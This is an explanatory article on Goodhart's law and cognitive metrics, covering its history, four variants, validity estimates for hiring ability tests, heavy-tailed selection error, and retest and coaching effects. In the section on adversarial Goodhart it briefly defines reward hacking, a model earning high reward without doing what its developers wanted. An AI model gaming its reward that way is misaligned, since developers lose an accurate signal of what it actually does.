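# Goodhart's law and cognitive metrics: how measures of reasoning are distorted when AI training and hiring reward them

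## What a cognitive metric is, and how rewarding it can spoil it

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people have something to gain by raising it. Cognitive metrics are one kind of measure it affects. They are the numbers people use to judge how well a person or an AI system reasons, learns or solves problems. For example, an employer might give applicants for a graduate job a half-hour test of number series and diagrams, then interview only the highest scorers. A company that builds language models might run each candidate version on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models), such as a few hundred competition mathematics problems, and release the version that solves the most.

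The employer and the company both care about reasoning, which they cannot observe directly. Psychologists call the ability that a test is meant to measure the construct. The score is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one cares about. There is often more than one step between the two. The employer wants good work, and uses the test score as a sign of reasoning ability and reasoning ability as a sign of future good work. If the job depends mostly on patience, an employer can use a test that tracks reasoning closely and still hire poor employees. A measure becomes a target when someone attaches rewards, jobs or training signals (the feedback a developer uses to adjust a model) to it.

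Reliability is the consistency of a score. A test is reliable if an applicant who takes an equivalent version next week ranks about the same among the other applicants. If a model solves 70% of the problems on one run of a benchmark and 55% on the next, a single run is unreliable. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. In hiring, researchers often express it as the correlation between test scores and later job performance, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. A very unreliable test cannot have high validity, because its scores depend too much on chance. A reliable test can still have almost no validity for a particular purpose. Typing speed, for example, changes little from day to day but reveals little about reasoning. Because validity depends on the conclusion, the same benchmark score can be good evidence that a model solves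 competition problems and poor evidence that it could plan an experiment.

An employer may estimate a test's validity using people who had no reason to prepare for it, then give the test to people with a strong incentive to do so. Goodhart's law concerns whether the estimate still holds under that incentive.

### The original statements

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, partly because of research by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In 1970 he had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending and steering by interest rates instead. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better rates, and within a couple of years the relationship broke down for broad money, the measure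 that included interest-bearing deposits and that the Bank preferred. The relationship held for a narrower measure of money. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (a 1975 paper, reprinted in 1984) describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy". He noticed that in other countries, too, the relationship that failed most clearly was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

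For a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he turned this into what he later called a jocular footnote, which said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Critics blamed the British breakdown on loose monetary policy, while Goodhart thought that the new incentives for banks explained a large part of it. Either way, his claim was about control. A relationship that holds while nobody acts on it may not hold once an authority does, even if nobody cheats.

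Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, was more concerned with cheating. His *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) stated two "pessimistic laws". The more decision-makers use a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. He illustrated both laws with police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Officers could leave complaints unrecorded, which falsified the figure. They could also reward a captured burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, which corrupted the justice process.

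Campbell's clearest example was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors brought teaching machines and individual instruction into schools to help children who had fallen behind. Their fee depended on each pupil's gain on an achievement test, and they taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Campbell thought that achievement tests may be valuable indicators under normal teaching "aimed at general competence", but that they lose this value and distort the teaching when scores become the goal. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, which it was, though the Texarkana case is hard to explain away. Versions of his law go back to 1969, which arguably makes it older than Goodhart's.

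The best-known wording came two decades later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on auditing in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She took the law from a book chapter by Keith Hoskin and rephrased it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She gave the example of degree classes. The more an upper second becomes what everyone expects, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Her version is much stronger than Goodhart's because it drops his "tend to" and any mention of control. Taken literally, it would mean giving up exams altogether, since every exam with consequences is a target.

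### Four ways for the link to fail

Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which builds on Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). They imagine a regulator who cannot observe their goal, G, and therefore accepts everything that scores above some threshold on a metric, M. In hiring, the regulator is the employer and the threshold is the cut-off score.

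Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect metric. If M equals G plus random noise, a very high M usually reflects a high G and some good luck. The top scorer among 500 applicants on a reasoning test is probably an excellent reasoner who also had a good day, so her ability is probably a little less exceptional than her score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable. Garrabrant also considers it the most benign of the four, because the employer should still prefer the top scorer but expect somewhat less of her.

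In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches values so unusual that the metric's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Similarly, a test of fairly easy questions separates weak reasoners from average ones, but near full marks the remaining differences come mostly from careless slips, so an employer who accepts only perfect scores is selecting for carefulness.

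Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise a metric instead of only using it to select people. If a school sees that pupils with large vocabularies reason well and drills everyone in word lists, it may raise vocabulary scores without improving reasoning. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a subtler version, in which two tests correlate partly because general test-taking skill raises scores on both. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, the correlation is likely to fall. The pupils need not be worse off, but their scores become less useful for deciding what to do next.

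Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims, such as an applicant who wants the job and buys a leaked copy of the questions. The reward itself can create the adversary, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. In their model, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked because it used to be constant. Familiarity with the format of a reasoning test could be such a cause. It hardly varies while nobody practises, so it does no harm to the test, but once a job depends on the score, applicants have a reason to practise. A closely related problem in AI training is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

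According to Garrabrant, causal Goodhart can be recognised because it goes away if one picks cases that already have a high score instead of acting to raise the score. For example, choosing between finished algorithms by their results on test inputs does not change how well any of them performs. So a company that compares finished models on a benchmark avoids causal Goodhart at that step, though not regressional Goodhart. It loses this protection when it starts training models to raise the benchmark score. The amount of damage also depends on how the metric's error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the law is very weak when the error is normally distributed, but that error with sufficiently heavy tails can make metric and goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

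Demski and Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the regressional variant of Goodhart's law tends to appear under the lightest optimisation, followed roughly by the causal, extremal and adversarial variants as the pressure grows. A small pilot can therefore make a test look sounder than it will be when thousands of applicants are preparing for it.

It is less clear how well the four categories fit the law's history. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that the categories do not match what Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed, while Garrabrant, in his post, calls the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind Goodhart's law. Some readers have objected that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law at all. They have a point, because an imperfect test will overstate the ability of its top scorers even if none of them knows that a job depends on it.

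### Taking the score for the ability

In all four variants, the people who use the score may know that it is only a proxy. Surrogation happens when they forget this. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who coined the term in a 2012 paper on incentive pay, used it for managers who act as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a manager who has to make customers more satisfied comes to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. The researchers found that managers favoured choices that maximised the measure even when these worked against the strategy it was meant to support, and that tying pay to a single measure strengthened this tendency. Self-interest does not fully explain the tendency, because it persisted after the incentive was removed and even when maximising the measure meant forgoing money.

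Their proposed explanation is attribute substitution, a mental shortcut in which a person facing a hard judgement makes an easier one instead. It can happen only when the real attribute is hard to assess, a substitute is readily available, and the person does not consciously reject the swap. Reasoning ability and a test score seem to fit these conditions well. In later work with other colleagues, Tayler found that showing managers a measure can be enough to cause the substitution, even when their pay is not tied to it. All this research concerns managers and business strategy, so extending it to recruiters and AI developers is an inference, though a modest one. An employer who has come to believe that the score is reasoning ability has no reason to check one against the other, so the four failures above can go unnoticed for years.

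The Texarkana contractors had made the same substitution, at least as a line of defence, when they argued that the score was the goal.

### Weak tests, spoiled tests and real gains

When high scorers disappoint, the cause is often a test that predicted poorly even before its scores were rewarded, rather than Goodhart's law. Suppose the employer's reasoning test correlated only weakly with job performance in a trial where the scores had no consequences. Hiring by that test will go badly. The employer needs a better test, because removing the reward would not make the scores more predictive.

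A test is spoiled if it worked before it was rewarded and works less well because of the reward. Goodhart returned to this case nearly fifty years after his footnote, in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper analyses a prediction formula fitted to clean data and then applied to people who can shift their inputs at a cost. If the cost grows with the square of the shift, the bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the formula. For example, suppose there is one input, each unit of it adds *w* to the prediction, and moving it by *m* units costs a person *cm*²/2. The person's net gain, *wm* − *cm*²/2, is largest at *m* = *w*/*c*, which raises the prediction by *w*²/*c*. In this model, if an employer doubles the weight on a test score, applicants shift the score twice as far and the bias quadruples.

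A reward can also work as its designer hoped. An applicant who learns to handle proportions to pass the test, and then uses them at work, has raised both her score and her ability. This is not score inflation, which is a rise in scores larger than the rise in the construct. Several attempts to formalise Goodhart's law mathematically, including Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's *On the strength of goodhart's law*, address the difference between proxies that are helpful to optimise and those that are harmful to optimise.

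A change in the correlation between score and ability does not show which of these has happened. Suppose ability varies among pupils with a variance (a measure of spread) of 4, and luck on the day adds a variance of 1 to their scores. Score and ability then correlate at √(4/5), about 0.89. Good teaching then brings the weaker pupils closer to the strongest, reducing the variance in ability to 1 while the variance from luck stays the same. The correlation falls to √(1/2), about 0.71, even though no pupil reasons worse than before and many reason better. This could be why Strathern's upper seconds stopped distinguishing between students.

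Rewarding a metric can also inflate scores without changing their correlation with reasoning, as when practice with the format adds five points to everyone's score but improves no one's reasoning. An employer who only ranks applicants is unaffected, but a company that sells the practice and advertises the five points as better thinking is making a false claim. Telling a spoiled test from a real gain requires evidence of ability that does not come from the rewarded score.

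Many cases combine real learning with distortion of the score. Teaching the answers to particular questions, as the contractors did, plainly spoils a test. Campbell noted that people were still debating a milder practice, tutoring pupils on similar questions from other tests. Such tutoring may teach a child some arithmetic and some familiarity with the format, both of which raise the score.

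## Picking the highest scorers on an imperfect test

The top scorers on a reasoning test are usually a little less able than their scores suggest. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. To work out how much less able they are, we can model the score M as M = G + ξ, where G is, for now, reasoning ability and ξ is an error that averages zero across all applicants.

People who score 130 on a test with an average score of 100 must have an average ability below 130. Some of them have an ability of 125 and gained five points by luck, while others have an ability of 135 and lost five. Good and bad luck are equally common, but more people have an ability of 125 than of 135, so the lucky group is larger. The same holds for gains and losses of any other size.

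The size of the gap depends on how much of the spread in scores comes from error. If ability and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), people who score *m* have an average ability of

μ + (*m* − μ) × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(ξ)],

where μ is the average score and Var is the variance. With a variance of 180 for ability and 45 for error, the fraction is 0.8, so people who score 130 have an average ability of 124. This fraction is also the usual numerical measure of a test's reliability.

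*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows ability and error to be related. Its version of the fraction, derived for very high cut-offs, adds the covariance of the two (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) once to the top and twice to the bottom. Suppose abler applicants tend to take the test in quieter rooms, giving a covariance of 30. The fraction falls to 0.74, and the estimated ability for a score of 130 is 122. If they instead get bored and make careless slips, giving a covariance of −30, the estimate rises to 127.

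An employer cares more about work than about ability, so now let G be job performance. The error then includes every other reason why a person's score and performance differ, and it is much larger. The formula becomes simpler if scores and performance are both expressed in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread; one SD above the mean is about the 84th percentile. It is then

expected performance = validity × test score,

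where validity is the correlation between the two.

Suppose the employer hires the top 5% of applicants. If scores follow a normal distribution, the hires average 2.06 SD above the mean (the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, 0.103, divided by 0.05). With a validity of 0.51, the average hire should perform 0.51 × 2.06 = 1.05 SD better than the average applicant. Other validities and cut-offs give the following gains.

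| Share of applicants hired | Average score of those hired (SD) | Gain at validity 0.51 (SD) | Gain at 0.31 (SD) | Gain at 0.22 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

An employer who takes the top 20% on a test with a validity of 0.51 does better than one who takes the top 5% at 0.31. With the weaker test, about a quarter of that top 5% would perform worse than the average applicant. Psychologists have proposed both validities, so it matters a good deal which is right.

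### Where the estimates come from

For more than twenty years, the standard figure for the correlation between general mental ability tests and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review of hiring methods by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. General mental ability is the broad capacity that different ability tests have in common. The US Employment Service had given its General Aptitude Test Battery to workers in hundreds of jobs and compared their scores with their supervisors' ratings. Schmidt and Hunter used the results for jobs of medium complexity.

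The correlation in these studies averaged only 0.28, and two statistical corrections nearly doubled it. The first allows for noise in the ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which lowers the correlation between ratings and anything else. Hunter assumed the ratings had a reliability of 0.60 and divided 0.28 by the square root of 0.60, which gives 0.36.

The second correction is for range restriction, a narrower spread of scores among the people studied than among applicants. If a firm hires only people who score above 70, a study of its staff cannot show how someone who scored 40 would have performed, and the correlation among staff will be lower than the correlation among applicants. Hunter estimated that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among workers in a given job. Correcting for this raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.51.

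*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rejects the second correction. Range restriction is severe when employers select on the test itself. Hiring the top half of applicants, for example, cuts the SD of their scores to 0.60 of its original value. But the employers in Hunter's data had chosen their workers by other means, such as interviews, which narrow the spread of test scores only to the extent that they correlate with the test. The researchers found no other type of hiring method that correlated with ability much above 0.50. At a correlation of 0.50, the spread shrinks by 10% at most, unless the employer is extremely selective. Hunter's figure of 1.5 would have required a correlation of at least 0.80.

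Sackett and colleagues therefore corrected only for noise in the ratings. In an article for SIOP, the American professional society for this branch of psychology, O'Shea and Luscombe summed up part of the advice as "when in doubt, don't correct". Sackett and colleagues combined the American data, this time for jobs of all levels of complexity, with two European meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) and arrived at 0.31. Adding a modest correction for range restriction and assuming noisier ratings raises this only to 0.36. Validity also varies between settings, and they estimate that it is below 0.13 in about one setting in ten. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, averaged higher, at 0.42, but their validity varied even more.

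All these estimates rest on twentieth-century data. For *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), Sackett and other colleagues collected studies from this century. Across 153 samples with 40,740 people, the average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. Dolan (2026), in *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed*, reported on a newer synthesis in the *Journal of Business and Psychology* that covers over 109,000 workers in more than 200 recent samples. It found that ability tests have less than half the predictive power of the textbook benchmark. If that benchmark is 0.51, the new estimate is below 0.26. The two collections probably share many samples, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent collections would be.

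### The case for a higher figure

Several psychologists think the revision went too far. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select on ability even when they give no test. Schools and universities sort people by ability, interviews partly measure it, and people move towards jobs that suit them. The spread of ability within a job is therefore narrower than among applicants, and much narrower than in the general population. He also objects to comparing a figure for jobs of medium complexity with one for all jobs, because ability predicts performance better in complex work. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, another reply to the revision, similarly defends correcting for range restriction in studies of existing employees.

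Kulikowski is surely right about the sorting, but much of it happens before anyone applies. A hospital that hires only qualified doctors needs to know how well a test distinguishes between them. A validity estimate corrected to match the spread of ability in the whole workforce would exaggerate how useful the test is to the hospital.

In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes defend the old correction on historical grounds. State employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer unemployed people to all sorts of jobs, so the relevant pool was close to the whole workforce. They doubt that people had already sorted themselves into jobs by ability, since people estimate their own ability poorly and only 4% of the studies concerned jobs that required a degree. This is hard to reconcile with Kulikowski's argument, which relies on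 such sorting. But they accept that validity may be lower when an employer chooses among its own applicants and judges the results by supervisors' ratings, as most employers do.

Their stronger argument is that a supervisor's rating is itself a proxy for good work, so a test can correlate poorly with it because the rating is a bad measure. Cucina and Hayes reanalysed older data in which workers had also taken hands-on tests of the tasks in their jobs. Ability correlated at 0.49 with the hands-on results and at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. They had corrected both figures for unreliability but not for range restriction, so the contrast does not depend on the disputed step. The gap was wider in a large US Army project, where ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers and at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, after correction for range restriction. However, the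 proficiency measure included written tests of job knowledge, so part of that correlation may reflect skill at taking tests.

Sackett replied that hands-on tests show what people can do at their best, while employers usually care about what they do on an ordinary day. Cucina and Hayes answer that participants often know the results are only for research, and so may not be trying their hardest. Neither point settles the matter, but ability tests seem to be better at predicting whether people can do a task than at predicting what supervisors think of them. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, likewise found that validity depends on the measure of performance. They reanalysed 467 technical reports on the American test battery, and their estimates were slightly lower than earlier ones.

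Researchers also disagree about whether employers should use the tests at all. Woods and Patterson have questioned how far employers should rely on them when choosing graduates and professionals. In *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), including Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, argue that the tests should still be used in hiring and admissions. Lower validity does not by itself settle the question. As Kulikowski points out, a manager can buy an ability test off the shelf, whereas a good structured interview takes time, money and trained interviewers. For a small firm that receives hundreds of applications, a cheap test with a validity of 0.22 may still be worthwhile.

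The range from 0.22 to 0.31 is better supported than 0.51 for the employer in the table, who chooses among actual applicants and judges them by supervisors' ratings. A higher figure is plausible for an employer who mainly needs people to master difficult tasks.

### Is the decline a case of Goodhart's law?

The estimates fell from 0.51 to 0.31 to 0.22, but the first drop comes mainly from a different treatment of data that includes the same American studies. It doesn't show that the measure got worse as more employers used it. In those studies, the employers never used the scores to hire, so the workers had little reason to prepare for the test or cheat on it.

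The second drop reflects a change in the data, since correlations were lower in recent studies even before any correction. Gaming could have contributed, but the American test battery's average correlation also fell, from 0.25 in earlier studies to 0.21 in later ones, even though the scores did not affect hiring in either group.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024) offer another explanation in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity coefficients*. They analysed 649 validity estimates from four periods, based on the American battery and the Wonderlic, a short ability test popular with employers. In the most extreme comparison, the share of variation in performance that scores could explain fell from 42.3% to 2.6%. Over the same periods, applicants for a given job became more alike in their Wonderlic scores. They attribute both trends to rising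 education, partly because employers increasingly use degrees as a substitute for measuring ability. If a degree requirement has already removed most of the weaker reasoners, the remaining applicants differ less in ability, so their test scores explain less of the variation in their performance.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.31, and the SD of applicants' scores then shrinks by 30%, while each point still goes with the same difference in performance. The validity falls to 0.22 without any change in the test or in how people take it. This calculation doesn't establish whether applicant pools have narrowed that much, and the amount of narrowing surely differs between occupations.

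Cucina and Hayes find the decline in validity paradoxical, because jobs have become more complex and ability should therefore matter more. Narrower applicant pools could explain the decline if they have reduced validity by more than complexity has raised it.

A better test of Goodhart's law would compare people who had something to gain from a high score with people who did not. Cucina and Hayes cite a 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs that comes close to this comparison. The average correlation was 0.23 in studies that tested people before they started the job and 0.21 in studies of existing employees. If applicants' efforts to look good had spoiled the tests, we would expect the correlation to be clearly lower in the first group of studies. This evidence is modest and predates online testing. The lower recent estimates are a reason to expect less from ability tests, but they do not show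 that rewarding high scores has made the tests worse.

### When a stricter cut-off backfires

In the table above, a stricter cut-off always leads to better hires. This result depends on assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang examined other distributions by calculating the correlation between score and goal among only the candidates who pass the cut-off.

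With normal errors, this correlation slowly approaches zero as the cut-off rises, again because of range restriction, but the average quality of the selected candidates keeps improving. With a validity of 0.31, the correlation between score and performance within the top 5% is only about 0.12, even though these people perform 0.64 SD better than the average applicant. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern the benign form of Goodhart's law. An employer who finds almost no relation between test scores and performance among its staff therefore cannot conclude from this that the test was useless for choosing them.

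El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection no longer helps. They found this when the goal has an upper limit and errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common than under the bell curve. Beyond a certain point, raising the cut-off makes the people selected neither better nor worse on average.

In the strong form, higher scores go with lower ability among the people who pass. This can happen when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Suppose abilities range from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 5. Someone with an ability of 1 needs at least 4 points of luck to pass, and someone with an ability of 0 needs at least 5. If luck follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, people who need more luck to pass also exceed the cut-off by more, on average, when they do. If the average luck of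 those who pass is one and a half times the minimum they needed, people with an ability of 1 score 1 + 6 = 7 on average, and people with an ability of 0 score 7.5. An employer who then takes only the highest scorers among those who passed will favour the less able.

When ability also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. The very top scores are excellent evidence of ability if extreme ability is more common than extreme error. If extreme error is much more common, the correlation between score and ability turns negative, but perhaps only at a cut-off few selectors would reach. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, this happened at around the top one in four million.

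For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on selectivity. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than the top 49% could be counterproductive, and with 0.99, fewer than the top 14%. They derived the rule for small errors, so it gives no usable limit for a hiring test with a validity of 0.31, but it shows that a high overall correlation offers little protection at the extremes. In their simulation of a system that recommends content to a user, the designer's measure underestimated how strongly past content would shape the user's preferences. Measure and goal correlated at 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the system, but the version that scored highest on the measure achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available version.

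As long as errors are independent of ability, picking the top scorers cannot be worse than a lottery, because a more able person always has at least as good a chance of passing any cut-off. A stricter cut-off can still be worse than a looser one. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, where ability is bounded and errors follow a power law, the average ability of those selected rises with the cut-off, then falls back to that of a random pick. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that it can fall below that level when the largest errors occur mostly among the least able. In their example, it approaches the lowest possible value as the cut-off rises.

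Errors on a real test can't follow a power law exactly, because nobody can score more than full marks, but a few very large errors among many small ones have a similar effect. The large errors could come from leaked answers, a stand-in taking the test, an AI system answering the questions, or faulty scoring software. Even if nobody cheats, errors have heavier tails than the bell curve when a test is much noisier for some applicants than for others.

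Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 20 of them, of average ability, have the answers and get full marks. The other 980 take the test honestly, and its reliability for them is 0.8. If the employer interviews the top 200, their average ability is 1.16 SD above the mean for all applicants. For the top 100 it is 1.32 SD, because fewer of them are mediocre honest candidates. For the top 50 it falls to 1.21 SD, because 20 of the 50 are cheats. The top 20 are all cheats, so interviewing them is no better than interviewing 20 applicants chosen at random. If weaker applicants are more likely to seek out the answers, it is worse.

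## Practice and coaching for ability tests

Even without leaked answers, an applicant who has taken an ability test before will often beat an equally able rival who hasn't. People usually score higher the second time they take the same or an equivalent test, which psychologists call the retest effect. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier findings that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants to employers and educational institutions take an ability test more than once.

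The gain depends partly on how closely the new test resembles the old one. In meta-analyses, it averages 0.37 to 0.42 SD when people repeat the identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 SD when they take an alternate form with different questions, according to a review by Sommer and Arendasy (2025), *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. But if the new questions differ only superficially, such as applying the same rule to triangles instead of circles, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. Gains are smaller when more time passes between tests, but they are still noticeable after several years.

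A gain of 0.4 SD moves a median candidate to about the 66th percentile. The same gain matters even more at a strict cut-off. If 5% of first-time applicants reach the cut-off, about 11% of equally able people will reach it after practice raises their scores by 0.4 SD.

Gains in real selection are at least as large. *Investigating retesting effects in a personnel selection context* (Dunlop, Morrison and Cordery, 2011) found a gain of about 0.4 SD among people who reapplied to be firefighters. The largest meta-analysis, *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), covers 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third attempt. *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) found faster improvement. It tested 203 people three times, and their scores rose by about 10 IQ points, or two thirds of an SD,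 with each new attempt. Memory tasks showed the largest gains and creativity tasks the smallest. One study of this size is a weak reason to revise the averages, but it shows that they can understate gains on a particular test.

### Why scores rise

*An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests* (Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad, 2007) proposes three groups of causes for score changes on retesting, each with a different effect on validity.

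- **Growth in ability.** Taking the test exercises the ability it measures. The higher score is then accurate, and the test is as valid as before.
- **Removal of obstacles.** People are less anxious the second time and understand the rules better. Their first score was too low, so the second is more valid.
- **Test-specific skill.** People learn tricks that work only on this kind of test, such as ruling out wrong options instead of solving the problem. Scores rise without the ability, and validity falls.

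Growth in ability is unlikely to be the main cause. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) points out that validity has often changed after retesting, which would not happen if only the ability had grown. It is also hard to believe that two earlier sittings made Pallentin and colleagues' participants about 20 IQ points more intelligent, which is how much their scores rose between the first and third attempts.

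Anxiety seems to explain part of the gain. In *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability* (Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling, 2019), volunteers took a figural matrices test, which involves working out the missing picture in a grid, in seven sessions. The researchers separated two reasons why anxious people might score lower: anxiety could disrupt their thinking, or weaker reasoners could have more reason to be anxious. They found disruption only in the first two sessions. It fell substantially at the second, when scores also rose the most. However, scores kept rising until the fourth session, after anxiety had stopped disrupting performance.

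The later gains fit test-specific skill better. Sommer and Arendasy favour an explanation called strategy refinement, in which people try different ways of solving a type of question, remember how quickly and reliably each one worked, and gradually get better at choosing the right method for each question. They can do this only if a question leaves them some mental capacity to spare, so they learn most from questions they find fairly easy. This would explain why identical tests produce larger gains than alternate forms, and why the gains build up over several attempts before levelling off.

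It also predicts that people will learn less from adaptive tests. In these tests, a computer picks questions that each person has about an even chance of solving, and such questions leave less spare capacity for learning. Sommer and Arendasy report that retest effects are indeed smaller when the first test is adaptive.

### Coaching

Sommer and Arendasy distinguish three ways to prepare for a test beyond retaking it. Familiarisation, which only explains how the test works, reduces anxiety but has a negligible effect on scores. Practice on sample questions raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 SD. Coaching, in which an instructor adds teaching, feedback and advice on strategy, raises them by 0.33 to 0.64 SD. Most of the benefit of coaching seems to come from the practice it includes, since instruction alone adds little.

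Familiarisation has a negligible effect, which suggests that nerves and confusion account for only a small part of the usual gain. However, taking a real test may calm people in a way that reading about it cannot.

Some estimates are higher. In *De 'slimme' sollicitant* (roughly, "The smart applicant"), Bloemers calls effects of 0.5 to 1 SD quite normal for people who prepare for intelligence tests in job selection. Practice between two attempts also adds to the retest effect. In Philipp Alexander Freund and Heinz Holling's experiment with figural matrices, students who trained online every day between tests gained 0.97 SD, while those who did not train gained 0.49 SD.

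### Do the gains reflect general ability?

An employer who uses an ability test usually cares about general mental ability, not skill at matrix puzzles. If practice improved general ability, people who practised one kind of test should also do better on other kinds. Sommer and Arendasy conclude from many studies, including some of their own, that this does not happen and that the gains are limited to the narrow skills people practised.

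A test's g loading is how strongly its scores reflect general ability. In *Practice and Coaching on IQ Tests*, te Nijenhuis, Voskuijl and Schijve (2001) examined whether tests with higher g loadings are harder to prepare for. Their data supported the idea that these tests are harder to coach for, but not that they are harder to improve on through simple practice. They also found evidence that both practice and coaching make a set of tests a weaker measure of general ability.

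Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad found a more alarming result among 941 candidates who took a high-stakes ability test. The candidates' retest scores reflected general ability less and memory more than their first scores did, and no longer predicted later performance.

This conflicts with much of the research that Sommer and Arendasy review, in which tests kept the same relationship to general ability after retesting or preparation (a property called measurement invariance). Memorised questions may explain some of the disagreement. Sommer and Arendasy warn that scores may depend more on long-term memory when a test reuses questions that earlier candidates have passed on. The complete loss of validity in one sample is probably not typical. Neither side treats the gains as growth in general ability.

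Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005), in *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings*, found that repeat candidates scored half a standard deviation higher on an ability test. They also found that a given score predicted better performance if the candidate had reached it on the first attempt.

Practice is only part of the reason, because the earlier, lower score is also evidence. On the test in the earlier example (average 100, reliability 0.8), a candidate with a single score of 130 had an expected ability of 124. If another candidate scores 115 and then 130, her average is 122.5. The average of two attempts has a reliability of 0.89, so her expected ability is 120 even if practice has no effect. If practice added 6 points to her second score, the estimate drops to 117. An employer who keeps only the latest score would treat the two candidates as equals.

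### Familiarity with the Cognitive Reflection Test

The Cognitive Reflection Test looks especially easy to spoil. It has only three questions, each with an intuitive wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Researchers use the test to measure willingness to check an intuition, but anyone who has seen a question explained has less need to check.

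Many people have already seen the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (Haigh, 2016) found that more than half of 142 online volunteers had seen at least one of the questions before. These volunteers averaged 2.36 correct answers out of 3, compared with 1.48 for the rest. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Stieger and Reips, 2016) found that 44% of 2,272 people had prior experience, and that they scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than those without it. Familiarity is even more common among study participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *Upon Repeated Reflection* cites a 2015 study in which more than 75% of such participants said they had seen the test.

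Comparing people who report having seen the Cognitive Reflection Test with people who don't exaggerates the effect of exposure. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) followed 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers who took the test up to 25 times. Each exposure raised the average score by 0.024 questions, whereas self-reported exposure implied an effect of 0.829. The estimates differ mainly because people who are good at such problems are also better at remembering them. Among returning participants, all of whom had seen the three questions, those who said they had seen none averaged 1.10 correct, while those who remembered all three averaged 1.97. Participants who took the test more times also tended to score higher on their first attempt.

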